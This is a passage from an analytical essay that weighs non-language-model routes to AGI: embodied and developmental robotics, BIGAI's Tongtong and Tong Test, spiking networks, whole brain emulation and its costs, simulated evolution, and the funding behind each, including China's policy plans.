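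### What the American companies are after

Physical Intelligence is a good example of recent progress. In April 2025 it tested a model called π0.5 in homes that were not in the training data, and the model tidied kitchens and bedrooms there. In November it reported that reinforcement learning had more than doubled a later model's throughput on some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved its failure rate, so a robot that had failed one time in five would still fail one time in ten.

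Robots still have trouble with unfamiliar situations. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in August 2026 that weak generalisation was the biggest bottleneck in embodied AI, according to 文汇报's *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026).

The main American companies describe their relation to AGI in different ways:

| Company | Robot work | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini Robotics | AGI, with the robot model as a step towards AGI in the physical world |
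| Tesla | Optimus humanoid | Useful labour, and possibly a contribution to AGI |
| Figure | Humanoids for factories and homes | Useful labour, with humanoids as a way to deploy AGI |
| Nvidia | GR00T models for humanoids | "Human-level physical intelligence" |
| Physical Intelligence, Skild AI, Generalist | One model for many robots or tasks | General-purpose robots |
| 1X, Agility Robotics, Apptronik, Boston Dynamics | Humanoids for homes, warehouses or factories | Useful robots |

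Only Google DeepMind clearly seeks AGI, and its robots run on Gemini, its main route to that goal. Elon Musk came closest to making the embodiment argument in 2022, when he wrote that Tesla's AI might play a role in AGI because it trains against the outside world. Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, presents the humanoid as a way to put AGI to work, which assumes that the intelligence could come from somewhere else. Nvidia's goal of human-level physical intelligence is narrower than AGI, since a machine could reach it and still be useless at law or mathematics. The other companies are mostly trying to build robots that people will pay for, and no company in this group is developing a machine that starts like an infant and learns as a child does.

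### Raising a learner from infancy

Developmental robotics is the modern version of Turing's child machine. Its appeal, according to *Learning like a baby* (Guerin, 2011), is that a program that learnt like a baby might find a suitable form for common-sense knowledge by itself. Programmers had tried for decades to write this knowledge down by hand and failed, partly because they didn't know what form it should take.

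One of the first serious attempts was Gary Drescher's simulated infant of 1991, which had a hand, an eye and a mouth and occupied a seven-by-seven grid. It learnt rules that each consisted of a context, an action and a result. For example, if its hand was in front of its mouth and it moved the hand backwards, it predicted that the hand would touch the mouth. It also learnt a simple version of the idea that objects persist. When grabbing something had worked recently, the program switched on a marker to predict that grabbing would work again, and it switched the marker off when the object moved away.

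The program was extremely inefficient because it kept a separate rule for every context and result it was considering and checked all of them at every step. With ten conditions that can each be true, false or ignored, a single action has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible contexts. Harold Chaput's later version limited the number of rules and finished learning simple ones before building others on them. It reproduced everything Drescher's infant had learnt and also let a robot learn to find and pick up objects, which was progress but still a long way from common sense.

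*Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (Stefik and Price, 2023) sets out a fuller plan. A learner starts with innate competences, such as seeing and grasping objects. It develops others from its own experience and acquires the rest from people by imitation, teaching and eventually reading. The order matters because each stage depends on the ones before. A child learns to handle objects, then to carry out multi-step plans, then to set its own goals out of curiosity, and only then begins to learn much by imitating others, playing with them and talking.

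Projects of this kind have generally stopped at what Stefik and Price call the Speaking Gap, at the level of a child of two or three. The robots had played only by themselves, so they had little to talk about and nobody to negotiate with. Stefik and Price suggest places like a children's museum, where robots could play in water trays alongside people and other robots. The Reading Gap comes after that, where a learner must read information and judge whether to believe it.

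An engineer could quickly give such a robot fluent speech by connecting it to a language model. Stefik and Price would object that the words wouldn't be tied to anything the robot had seen or done. But in *Position*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) compare language models to the built-in expectations that newborns have, and suggest using them as one component of an embodied agent. This would save a lot of time, and any practical project would probably do it. However, if such an agent became generally intelligent, it would be hard to know how much of its intelligence came from its own experience and how much from the language model's training text.

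In *[FoR&AI] Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposes four milestones for machines: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language understanding of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. A two-year-old can recognise a chair that looks unlike any she has seen before and work out which rocks are good to sit on. Brooks gives no formal tests because he expects people would game them.

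### Tongtong and the Tong Test

The best-known child-like system today is Tongtong, the virtual child at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). According to the South China Morning Post's *World’s first AI child unveiled in Beijing by award-winning Chinese scientist*, Tongtong can fetch a stool to straighten an out-of-reach picture frame, and find a towel and wipe up spilt milk without being told to. The abstract of a BIGAI talk, ICLR's *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, describes three connected parts: a cognitive architecture, a set of functions for skills and another for values. The values produce goals, which is why Tongtong can act without instructions. BIGAI calls this approach "small data for large tasks", in contrast to systems that need a lot of data for each narrow task.

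BIGAI also designed the test. Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Tong Test*, define a task as a pair of sets of states, one for the start and one for the goal:

T = (φ_initial, φ_target)

Each set contains every situation that has certain features. In a task to fill a cup, for instance, φ_initial contains all scenes with an empty cup and φ_target all scenes with a full one, wherever the cup is and whatever else is in the room. A computer can combine objects, people and features to generate as many tasks as needed, so nobody can prepare for them individually.

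The test covers vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning, with five levels for each. It also has five levels of values, from survival needs to the interests of a group. An agent's result is six numbers, the highest level it reached in each area. The test of values is the most original part. For example, an examiner might leave a cup at the edge of a table, give no instructions and see whether the agent moves it somewhere safer. This tests initiative, but an agent could also pass because a programmer had written a rule about cups.

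BIGAI says that Tongtong performs at the level of a three- or four-year-old child, and the Beijing government (2024) has repeated the claim. BIGAI built Tongtong and also produced both the rating and the scale. Peng and colleagues describe how the test should work but don't report scores for any system, so the age is best treated as the developer's description of its own system.

BIGAI has been more open about the weaknesses of other agents. *TongSIM* (2025) presents a simulator with 115 indoor scenes and an outdoor city. Agents based on reinforcement learning or on multimodal language models did well at some tasks in it but poorly at long plans, complex spatial reasoning and social norms. The obvious next step would be for outsiders to compare Tongtong with a current language-model agent in the same unfamiliar home.

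In March 2026 BIGAI released a third version of Tongtong, which operates in a simulated town of 12 million square metres with more than 2,000 kinds of interactive object. The World Journal's *中關村論壇閉幕「通通3.0」跨越式升級 發布21項重大科技成果* (2026) reports that in a demonstration it looked for the owner of a lost cat by walking the streets and asking the characters it met. BIGAI also announced TongBrain, which is meant to transfer what Tongtong has learnt to real robots. If the transfer works, BIGAI could do most of the training in simulation, although Levine's objection to substitutes applies here too.

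### Does general intelligence need a body?

The case for embodiment rests on several premises, some much better than others. In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) begin by arguing that a sentence is somebody's interpretation of the world and leaves most of it out. Even knowing that a banana is ripe enough to eat, they argue, depends in the end on people having eaten bananas of that colour. This is true, but the speaker doesn't have to be one of those people. Most people know that death cap mushrooms are deadly without having tried one. Current models also learn from pictures and video, which leave out less than a sentence does.

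Paolo and colleagues add that a learner has to act in order to understand causes. They cite a 1963 experiment in which two kittens on a carousel saw the same things, but only one controlled the carousel's movement. Only that kitten's vision developed normally. The experiment is good evidence about how kittens learn to guide their movements by sight, but weaker evidence about reasoning, and the passive kitten caught up within days once it could walk about freely. Coding agents also act and see the results. Paolo and colleagues' definition of embodiment includes a network router that senses traffic and adapts to it, so it may include coding agents too. Under such a broad definition, general intelligence could require embodiment without requiring a robot.

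Tan and Jaiswal's point about planning is stronger. Even abstract planning depends on physical facts, because a plan is useless if the robot is too tall for the doorway or too heavy for the floor. But an engineer can work out what a floor will bear without standing on it. How firmly to hold a wet glass is much harder to write down, and a machine may need practice to learn it. Even so, a machine could meet the definition of AGI without mastering that skill.

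Another premise is that every intelligence we know of has a body. They all also evolved, eat and sleep, so we can't infer which of these traits intelligence requires. Brooks, who has spent much of his career building robots, wants programs that can look after their own needs "whether they are embodied or not", and compares human and machine methods to birds and aeroplanes.

Tan and Jaiswal also think that most discerning researchers wouldn't accept a machine as an AGI until it had successfully controlled a robot in the real world for a long time. They may be right, but a machine could be generally intelligent before it persuaded anyone. They anticipate the objection that walking and grasping belong to robotics, and answer that someone could set aside vision and language in the same way until only abstract reasoning was left. People who are paralysed, blind or deaf are generally intelligent,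 so no single one of these abilities seems essential. But nobody has ever met a person who lacked all of them from birth, so general intelligence may still require at least one.

When Tan and Jaiswal wrote in 2023, they could point to language models' made-up facts and poor common sense. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and agents now do software work that takes people hours. These results don't prove that a body is unnecessary for everything else. But the agents' clearest remaining weakness as researchers is their judgment, and it is hard to see how practice at physical tasks would improve it. The better part of the embodiment argument is that a mind should keep learning from what happens to it. That supports continual learning, which companies can pursue without robots.

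### What an upbringing would cost

Someone who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for 16 × 365 × 18, or about 105,000, hours before turning 18. A fleet of 10,000 robots would log that many in 10.5 hours. One of Levine's readers suggested having up to a million robots learn in parallel, though he wondered whether any computer could process all the data. Another pointed out that robots, unlike babies, can immediately pass on what they learn.

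However, each of the 10,000 robots would have only 10.5 hours of experience, so the pooled data would cover 10,000 first days but nothing that happens to a six-year-old child. To get further, the robots would have to combine what they had learnt, start the next stage together, and repeat this many times.

How long that takes depends on how much of the learning has to happen in order. Let s be the share of an upbringing that one learner must go through in sequence, and N the number of robots that can divide up the rest. Then

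time = 105,000 hours × (s + (1 − s)/N)

With 10,000 robots that never sleep, and teachers who work in shifts, the results are:

| Share that must happen in sequence | Time to reach 18 |
|---|---|
| None | 10.5 hours |
| 1% | 44 days |
| 10% | 1.2 years |
| 50% | 6 years |
| All of it | 12 years |

Extra robots stop helping very quickly. At 10%, a million robots would save less than half a day compared with 10,000.

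Nobody has measured s, and it probably differs between skills. In 2016 Google trained one network on about 800,000 grasp attempts pooled from up to 14 robot arms, so grasping seems to require very little sequential experience. Vision-language-action models also learn from shuffled recordings of many robots. Paolo and colleagues object that people learn from experiences that follow one another, and Stefik and Price's stages imply the same. Their objection is most plausible for social learning, because what a teacher says next depends on what the learner has just understood.

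The robotics company Generalist said in November 2025 that it had collected 270,000 hours of people and robots handling objects, which is more than two and a half waking childhoods. Its model handles objects well, but its abilities are nothing like a young adult's. This shows that the number of hours is a poor measure of what a child gets from experience. It doesn't settle whether pooled experience can replace an upbringing, because hardly anyone in those recordings was explaining, arguing or playing.

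If pooling fails, the main delay will come from repeated attempts. Designers are unlikely to choose the right innate competences the first time, and a fault in social understanding might not show until the learner reached the level of an eight-year-old. If they had to raise each design to 18 before they could judge it, five successive designs would take 60 years with robots that never sleep, or 90 years at a child's pace. If they could judge a design by the age of three, each attempt would take the sleepless robots two years, and five would take ten. Designers could also raise several designs at once, but they would still have to wait for the first generation to grow up before starting the second.

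Money would be a smaller problem. Paying a teacher $25 an hour for all 105,000 hours would cost about $2.6 million, and five upbringings would cost about $13 million, excluding robots and computing. Stefik and Price point out that developers could then copy the finished learner's memory instead of raising another. Spread over a million copies, the teaching cost of one upbringing would be $2.60 per copy. They also warn that identical copies would have the same security weaknesses.

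The long wait would put investors off. With the figures from the earlier example of the two laboratories, a 10% chance of AGI is worth $6.4 billion today if it comes after 12 years, but only $66 million if it comes after 60. To an investor who wants a 30% annual return, the same chance after 60 years is worth about $2,900.

### Who would pay for it

A private company might fund this work if the early stages predicted the later ones well enough for it to abandon bad designs after a few months. It would also need something to sell before the work was finished. A robot that folds laundry badly can improve in a customer's home, but a machine with the abilities of a two-year-old has little market. Stefik and Price expected commercial money to go to generative AI products that could make a profit within two or three years, so they called for publicly useful research centres instead.

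In a simulation running 100 times faster than real time, a 12-year childhood would take 44 days. Human teachers can't talk 100 times faster, so language models would have to do most of the teaching. The child would then learn about people largely from systems that had learnt about them from text. The project's backers would have to show that the child ended up knowing something its teachers didn't.

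A stall in language models would help the case for child-like learners only if the models lacked something that an upbringing is supposed to provide, such as the ability to learn steadily from a few experiences or to understand what other people want. Even then, the large laboratories would probably try to add continual learning to their existing models before they tried raising a child-like learner. They might borrow the idea of teaching in stages, since putting training tasks in a sensible order takes little extra work.

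That leaves governments and patient donors. BIGAI already works on the idea, and a Chinese national research programme funded the paper on the Tong Test. A few tens of millions of dollars would pay for teachers, robots and several attempts to get past the Speaking Gap. That is cheap for a hedge against the embodiment argument being right. Such a project could reach AGI before the language-model companies only if those companies stalled for many years, or if most childhood experiences turned out not to have to happen in sequence.

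## Copying the brain or repeating evolution

Anyone who designs a child-like learner has to guess which abilities it should start with. Researchers pursuing three other routes hope to take the answer from nature by borrowing mechanisms from the brain, copying a whole brain, or repeating evolution.

### Spikes and local learning

In an ordinary neural network, every unit passes on a number at every step, even if the number is close to zero. A unit in a spiking network keeps a running total of its input, and this total gradually leaks away. When the total passes a threshold, the unit sends a spike and starts again from zero. Suppose the total keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next, and the threshold is 1. An input of 0.3 per step takes it to 0.3, 0.57, 0.81 and then 1.03, so the unit fires on the fourth step. An input of 0.05 per step never takes it above 0.5, so the unit stays silent.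 Silent units use very little energy on neuromorphic chips, which are built for spiking networks.

Brains also seem to learn differently. LLM training relies on backpropagation, which measures the error at the output and works backwards through every layer to find how each parameter should change. A local learning rule uses only what is available at the connection itself. In the best-known one, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a connection gets stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. If the gap is t milliseconds, the size of the change is

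A × e^(−t/τ)

where A is the largest possible change and τ sets how quickly the effect fades. With τ at 20, a gap of 5 milliseconds produces 78% of the largest change and a gap of 60 produces only 5%.

A network that adjusts its connections according to the timing of spikes can keep learning while in use, which makes the rule attractive for continual learning. But the timing of two spikes carries no information about whether the network's answer was right. Researchers can add a reward signal that reaches every connection at once, somewhat like dopamine in the brain, but a single signal shared among billions of connections gives little information about how each one should change.

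### What SpikingBrain shows

*SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) presents a five-billion-parameter language model from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The model can run on spikes, but most of its knowledge came from Qwen3-4B, an ordinary LLM from Alibaba. The team replaced most of Qwen's attention layers, the parts that compare each token with earlier ones, with versions that need less computation. They then trained the result to imitate the original, using backpropagation rather than a local learning rule. The training took about 4,656 hours of processor time, or roughly $9,000 at $2 an hour.

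The spikes encode numbers. The model rounds each unit's output to an integer and writes it in binary over seven time steps, with a spike for every 1. The number five, 0000101, becomes two spikes and five silent steps. About 64% of the steps are silent, so a neuromorphic chip can skip them. Switching to spikes reduced accuracy by 0.69%, and in hardware simulations it cut power use by nearly half compared with ordinary 8-bit arithmetic. The units have neither the leak nor the hard reset of the example above, because these details make large networks hard to train on ordinary chips.

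Pan and colleagues compared the model with the one it came from:

| Test | Version | SpikingBrain2.0 | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | Instruction-tuned | 69.1 | 72.5 |
| Finding facts in long texts (RULER) | Base | 50.9 | 62.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Instruction-tuned | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | Instruction-tuned | 52.3 | 72.3 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Reasoning | 43.3 | 73.3 |

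These scores appear to be for the full-precision version, without spikes, so the gaps probably come from the new attention layers and the brief retraining. Pan and colleagues blame limited training data, which is plausible, but they haven't tested it with a longer training run. The model does, however, start answering about ten times sooner when its input is four million tokens long.

This is useful engineering but little evidence that brain-inspired AI can reach AGI. Almost everything the model can do comes from an ordinary transformer, and its makers recommend it for long documents and small devices. The evidence would be much stronger if a spiking network, or one with a local learning rule, acquired its abilities by itself and matched a transformer trained with the same compute. There is no sign of that yet at the scale of current LLMs.

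### Mapping a brain

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the emulation route in 2008, in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. They distinguished a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them because it reproduces the same internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with an LLM trained on somebody's diary. The LLM might imitate the diarist's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the diarist would recall the memory or report that it had none.

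Emulation takes four steps. First, researchers scan a preserved brain, usually by cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photographing each with an electron microscope. Software then reconstructs the wiring diagram, or connectome, by tracing every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Next, researchers work out how each neuron and connection behaves. Finally, a computer runs the model, preferably attached to a real or simulated body.

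The fruit fly's is the largest brain that anyone has mapped completely. By late 2025 the position was:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All, about ten times |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | All, in both sexes |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections unfinished |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 120,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre, few of them corrected |
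| Human | About 86 billion | About 16,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre, only 104 of them corrected |

The next complete map after the fly's and the zebrafish's would probably be a mouse's, which is about 500 times as large. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the images of a mouse brain would fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes, and those of a human brain would fill at least 2,000 times as much. Compression can shrink such images up to 128-fold.

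### What a mouse and a human would cost

The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and connectomes of small animals now cost about $100 per neuron. Mouse neurons cost more because they are bigger and have more branches. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* says that correcting the reconstruction of one mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more and costs about $1,000. At that price, a whole mouse brain would cost $70 billion. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that corrections would cost $7–21 billion and imaging another $200–300 million, and that the whole project would take up to 17 years.

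Schons, who led the 2025 report, now sees a way to do it in about five years for $100 million. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue with a polymer until ordinary light microscopes can see the connections. Protein barcodes give each neuron its own combination of colours, so it is easier to follow. PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing program from Google, cuts human correction about 80-fold. That saving alone would reduce Wellcome's estimate for corrections to between $90 million and $260 million. The essay that gives the $100 million figure also gives one in the low hundreds of millions, which seems more realistic because imaging would cost extra.

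For a human connectome, Schons multiplies by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion for the first and tens of billions for each later one. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would give a similar total of $86 billion. But projects at anything like today's prices have covered only small animals, and human neurons are harder to trace.

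A working emulation needs more than a map of the brain. Schons estimates about $1 billion for a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, and tens of billions for a human one by the late 2040s. The human figure is lower than his estimate for the first human connectome alone, presumably because he expects prices to keep falling. Both figures assume that someone first emulates a brain of under a million neurons, which he thinks will take three to eight years and about $100 million. He calls the budgets and dates optimistic, and allows for costs ten times as high and a delay of 20 to 50 years in the human case. A human emulation could therefore cost hundreds of billions of dollars and arrive in the 2090s.

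### From a map to a working brain

The hardest part of copying a brain is recording how its neurons fire over time. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see every spike. Even in the roundworm, the most anyone has recorded is about half. In mice, microscopes can follow about a million neurons, but only twice a second, whereas an emulation would ideally use about 200 readings a second. Recording a whole human brain at that rate would produce 17 trillion readings a second, and no known method comes close.

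Researchers would therefore have to infer most of a human brain's dynamics from its structure. An electron microscope shows the shape of a connection but very little of its chemistry, which affects how strongly one neuron influences another. The proposed solution is to study small animals in which both brain structure and activity can be measured, learn how structure predicts activity, and apply the result to larger brains. The plan is sensible, but nobody knows how well a rule learnt from a fish would work for a person.

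Research on flies offers some encouraging evidence. In 2024 a group at Berkeley built a model of the fly brain from its connectome, using simple leaky units and setting the strength of each link by the number of connections between the two neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, 91% of the model's 164 experimental predictions about feeding and grooming were correct. However, most of the model stayed inactive, and it couldn't fly, court or learn.

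Two years later a startup called Eon Systems connected a fly brain model to a virtual body. Eon's *Announcement* (2026) claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the "uploaded fly". Eon used the same kind of model, so the figure may well be the one from Berkeley, which did not measure how the virtual fly behaves. Eon also admitted that nobody had scanned the fly's body, so its staff had to decide how brain activity should move the legs. Within days, Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the fly as "very much a work-in-progress". Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, responded by calling for careful definitions and agreed measures of success.

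The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, which means by early 2028. The main American mapping programme expects to have scanned about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by then. To meet its deadline, Eon would need a much faster method than anyone has demonstrated or a much looser definition of emulation.

The summary of the 2025 report identifies a shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as what is holding the field back. Carboncopies, however, thinks maps have improved so much that the main difficulty is now building working models from them and checking that the models are right. Both could be correct, since a fly's wiring is now well known but its chemistry is not.

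Computers are no longer the main obstacle. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain at the level of spiking neurons would need about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Schons's figure is about 10¹⁹, which he thinks would take 20,000 GPUs, the processors used for AI. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran a network of 86 billion simulated neurons on 14,000 GPUs. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took ten hours, mainly because the processors had to wait for messages from each other. The run was more a test of the computer than a copy of a brain, since the team had guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one of its members and gave each neuron about 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

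Even a perfect human emulation might be a disappointing AGI at first. Running one on 20,000 GPUs rented at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour for the work of one researcher. Schons also expects the first emulations to combine data from many people rather than copy one. A person's knowledge depends on the particular strengths of their neural connections, so a composite brain might know very little and have to be taught, which would bring back the problem of raising a child-like learner.

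If emulation takes until the late 2040s, it will come first only if every faster route fails for two decades. Some people want it anyway, to provide trusted human thinking while others are building AGI and superintelligence. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers whether emulations could arrive soon enough to do this. Progress in AI could speed up emulation, but Schons doubts it would help enough, because much of the work involves handling tissue and waiting for chemical processes.

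### Repeating evolution

Evolution produced human intelligence without anyone understanding how, so a large enough computer could presumably do the same. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation this would take by adding up the computation done by all nervous systems since the first ones appeared. Her total, which she called the evolution anchor, was about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Spread over a billion years, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, that is roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations a second across all animals alive at the time. This is equivalent to 3 × 10²⁰ roundworms each doing 10,000 operations a second.

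If the largest recent training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the anchor is 2 × 10¹⁴ times as large. The time needed to close the gap, if compute grows by a factor g each year, is

years = ln(2 × 10¹⁴) / ln g

Closing the gap would take about 20 years with fivefold annual growth and 30 with threefold. But fivefold growth has depended on companies spending much more each year, as well as on better chips. If it continued for five more years and then slowed to 40% a year, the gap would take 79 years to close.

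Electricity is a more obvious limit. Current AI chips perform very roughly 10¹² operations per joule, so 10⁴¹ operations would use 10²⁹ joules, nearly a billion times the electricity the world generates in a year.

Even 10⁴¹ FLOP might not be enough to evolve intelligence on a computer. Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that observers exist only where evolution has produced them. If intelligent life appeared on only one suitable planet in a million, every observer would still live on one of those planets and might think evolution reliably produces intelligence. Repeating evolution would then take about a million attempts on average, or 10⁴⁷ FLOP. At fivefold annual growth, that adds nearly nine years.

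Shulman and Bostrom also looked for evidence that avoids this problem. Octopuses and crows evolved considerable intelligence separately from us, and we would exist whether or not they had. This suggests that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a clever animal fairly reliably. It doesn't show how reliably evolution can take the last step to human intelligence, because that has happened only once.

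Cotra's figure could also be far too high. Natural selection favors survival and reproduction, so most of what it selected for, such as resistance to disease, had little to do with intelligence. Engineers could select for intelligence directly, and could skip the evolution of simple animals such as worms by starting from a network that already works. On the other hand, Cotra counted only nervous systems, and a computer would also have to simulate enough of the animals' bodies and surroundings to make intelligence an advantage.

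It's hard to imagine anyone choosing this route unmodified. Testing a random mutation shows only whether the changed network did better or worse. Backpropagation calculates a useful direction for every parameter at once, including all the billions in a large network. An organisation that could afford 10⁴¹ FLOP would also have had the chance to try every other route with thousands or millions of times today's compute. It would resort to simulated evolution only if all of them had failed.

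Developers do use parts of the idea. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. Because the proposed changes are educated guesses, the system needs far fewer attempts than natural selection would. Judged by what its makers are counting on, AlphaEvolve is automated research by language models, with selection as a useful addition.

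### Who pays, and for what

The largest clear commitment to brain-inspired AGI comes from the Astera Institute, an American nonprofit. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) promises over $1 billion over the next decade. George's earlier company, Vicarious, became known for breaking text CAPTCHAs after training on very few examples. His new team will look for architectures that learn continuously, plan over long periods and identify which actions led to a delayed reward. Astera (2025) also announced more than $600 million over a decade for a neuroscience programme on how the brain produces experience and thought, though the two sums may overlap. The AGI commitment averages about $100 million a year, while Ineffable Intelligence raised more than $1 billion before it had a product.

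The first version of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' model had public funding from an academy programme for young scientists, the national science foundation and Beijing's science and technology plan, as well as support from a neuromorphic chip company in Shanghai (Pan, Chou and colleagues, 2025, *SpikingBrain*). Some of the team belong to a Beijing laboratory with "general intelligence" in its name, so AGI is presumably among their aims, although their papers mostly argue for efficiency.

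Japan's Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a small nonprofit founded in 2015, also wants AGI. It plans to build machine-learning modules that correspond to different parts of the brain and connect them in a similar way to those parts. Despite its name, it doesn't intend to emulate a brain.

Emulation has far fewer people than its ambitions require. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that under 500 worldwide work on it directly. Eon is openly trying to copy whole brains, but most of the money that helps emulation comes from people with other goals:

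- The American BRAIN Initiative, which pays for much of the mapping, wants treatments for brain disorders, according to NINDS's *Inventing the Future of Neuroscience*. It also hopes to turn findings about neural circuits into better AI. The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers dream big amid shifts in leadership, funding* quotes doubts about how much it can add when industry already spends so heavily.
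- The Allen Institute in Seattle has simulated a mouse cortex on a supercomputer so that scientists can do virtual experiments. Its newest large programme, described in Rice (2026), in *Allen Institute Launches $400M Brain Health Accelerator*, will spend $400 million over 14 years on diseases such as Alzheimer's and Parkinson's.
- Stanford researchers plan to collect brain data for five years and train a "digital twin" on it. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes questions about whether it is feasible or useful. A model trained only to predict recordings would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense.

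Medical funding will keep improving brain maps and recordings even if nobody cares about AGI, which makes emulation more robust than you would expect from its tiny workforce. But a medical funder can stop when it has a good model of one circuit or one disease. Somebody else would have to pay to emulate a whole human brain, and no organisation has offered close to the tens of billions that Schons thinks it would take.

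Brain-inspired AI would be much easier for a large laboratory to take up. Astera intends to share its research openly, so if George's team found something promising, OpenAI or Google could test it at a scale that Astera can't afford.

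## China's spread of bets

American companies mostly choose their own routes to AGI. The Chinese state backs several at once, according to two reports from CSET. Hannas and colleagues argued in January 2025 that China has a "state-driven, diverse AI development plan", which supports language models alongside embodied and brain-inspired AI. That December, Hannas and colleagues described embodied AI as a sustained national effort to enrich the economy and reach AGI. In a short commentary, CSET recommends copying China's approach by putting national resources behind several routes.

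If this is right, China is better prepared than the United States for progress in language models to stall. The plans and the robots exist, but it is much less clear that they are meant to lead to AGI.

### What the plans promise

Beijing's city government issued measures to promote general AI in May 2023. Four of the five items in one section concern language models, covering algorithms, training data, evaluation, and basic software and hardware. The fifth, as Hannas and colleagues report, calls for "exploring new paths", including embodied and brain-like intelligence. The number of items is a crude measure of priorities, but it suggests that officials saw language models as the main bet and the other approaches as hedges.

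The city's later plans for robots are far more specific. In February 2025 it announced that by 2027 it would develop over 100 key technologies, deploy about 10,000 robots with embodied AI and build an industrial cluster worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion), a target for the size of the industry rather than a public budget. Days later Li Qiang, the premier, included embodied intelligence in the national Government Work Report for the first time. About ten provinces and cities mentioned it or intelligent robots in their own reports, according to Hannas and colleagues.

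Many cities have also opened innovation centres, which are trying different designs. Beijing's centre has assembled a large standard dataset so that one "brain" can run several kinds of robot. Shanghai's has built a simulator that can train 100 kinds of robot with the same code. In Chengdu, engineers are using several small models that run on the robot itself, because a single large model would need a lot of cloud computing. The brain-inspired work has its own funding scheme, "one body, two wings", in which income from medical treatments pays for neuroscience aimed at advanced AI.

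The national Five-Year Plan of March 2026 runs to 2030. In Euclera's English translation, embodied AI is one of six examples of "industries of the future", along with quantum technology, nuclear fusion and others. Planners promise coordinated training environments for robots, practice in virtual and physical worlds, and faster commercialisation of humanoids. They also want to explore "diverse technology roadmaps" for these industries, which fits CSET's thesis quite well.

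AGI gets much less space. In Qian's translation, the plan says to "explore pathways" towards it. A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, complains that this is less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, but Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Both observations are fair. The wording makes it respectable for a state laboratory to work on AGI, but it commits nobody to a budget or a date.

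Some people also questioned whether Chinese officials meant AGI when they used the phrase 通用人工智能, which can equally mean general-purpose AI. According to an anonymous debate that ChinaTalk published in early 2025, China's top leaders used the phrase in 2023, and a few months later an article in the People's Daily explained it as AI that can do many tasks. Qian argues that the new plan must mean something more, because it mentions general-purpose large models separately. Qian seems right about what the phrase means, but this doesn't show how much the planners care about AGI.

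### What the papers and the money show

Hannas and colleagues counted Chinese papers on embodied AI from January 2022 to September 2025. The twelve leading institutions produced 199, including 43 from Tsinghua University. That is about one paper per institution per quarter. They searched titles and abstracts only for phrases such as "embodied AI", so they missed robotics research that goes by other names, and their table omits many companies that published only a few papers each. The real total must be higher, but 199 papers in nearly four years is thin evidence of a national drive towards AGI, particularly since a paper on embodied AI may have nothing to do with AGI.

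The search for the January report found 78 papers that mention both language models and general AI, of which the lead analyst rejected 15 as off topic. An expert then picked 24 of the remaining 63 as examples of Chinese research on the weaknesses that keep language models from becoming general. Six of the 24 list Zhu Songchun, the head of BIGAI, as an author, so a quarter of the examples come from him and his co-authors. Several others are about fine-tuning language models efficiently or adapting them to specialist subjects, which is what researchers do when they intend to keep using them.

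CSET's quotations from prominent scientists are more impressive, though some are out of date. In December 2025 CSET still cited Huang Tiejun's three paths from June 2023, which he has since dropped in favour of next-token prediction. It also quotes Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, in favour of embodied AGI, but Qian says Yao still regards large models as the foundation for everything that follows. CSET concedes that embodiment "per se will not lead automatically to AGI", and that the research might simply produce more useful robots.

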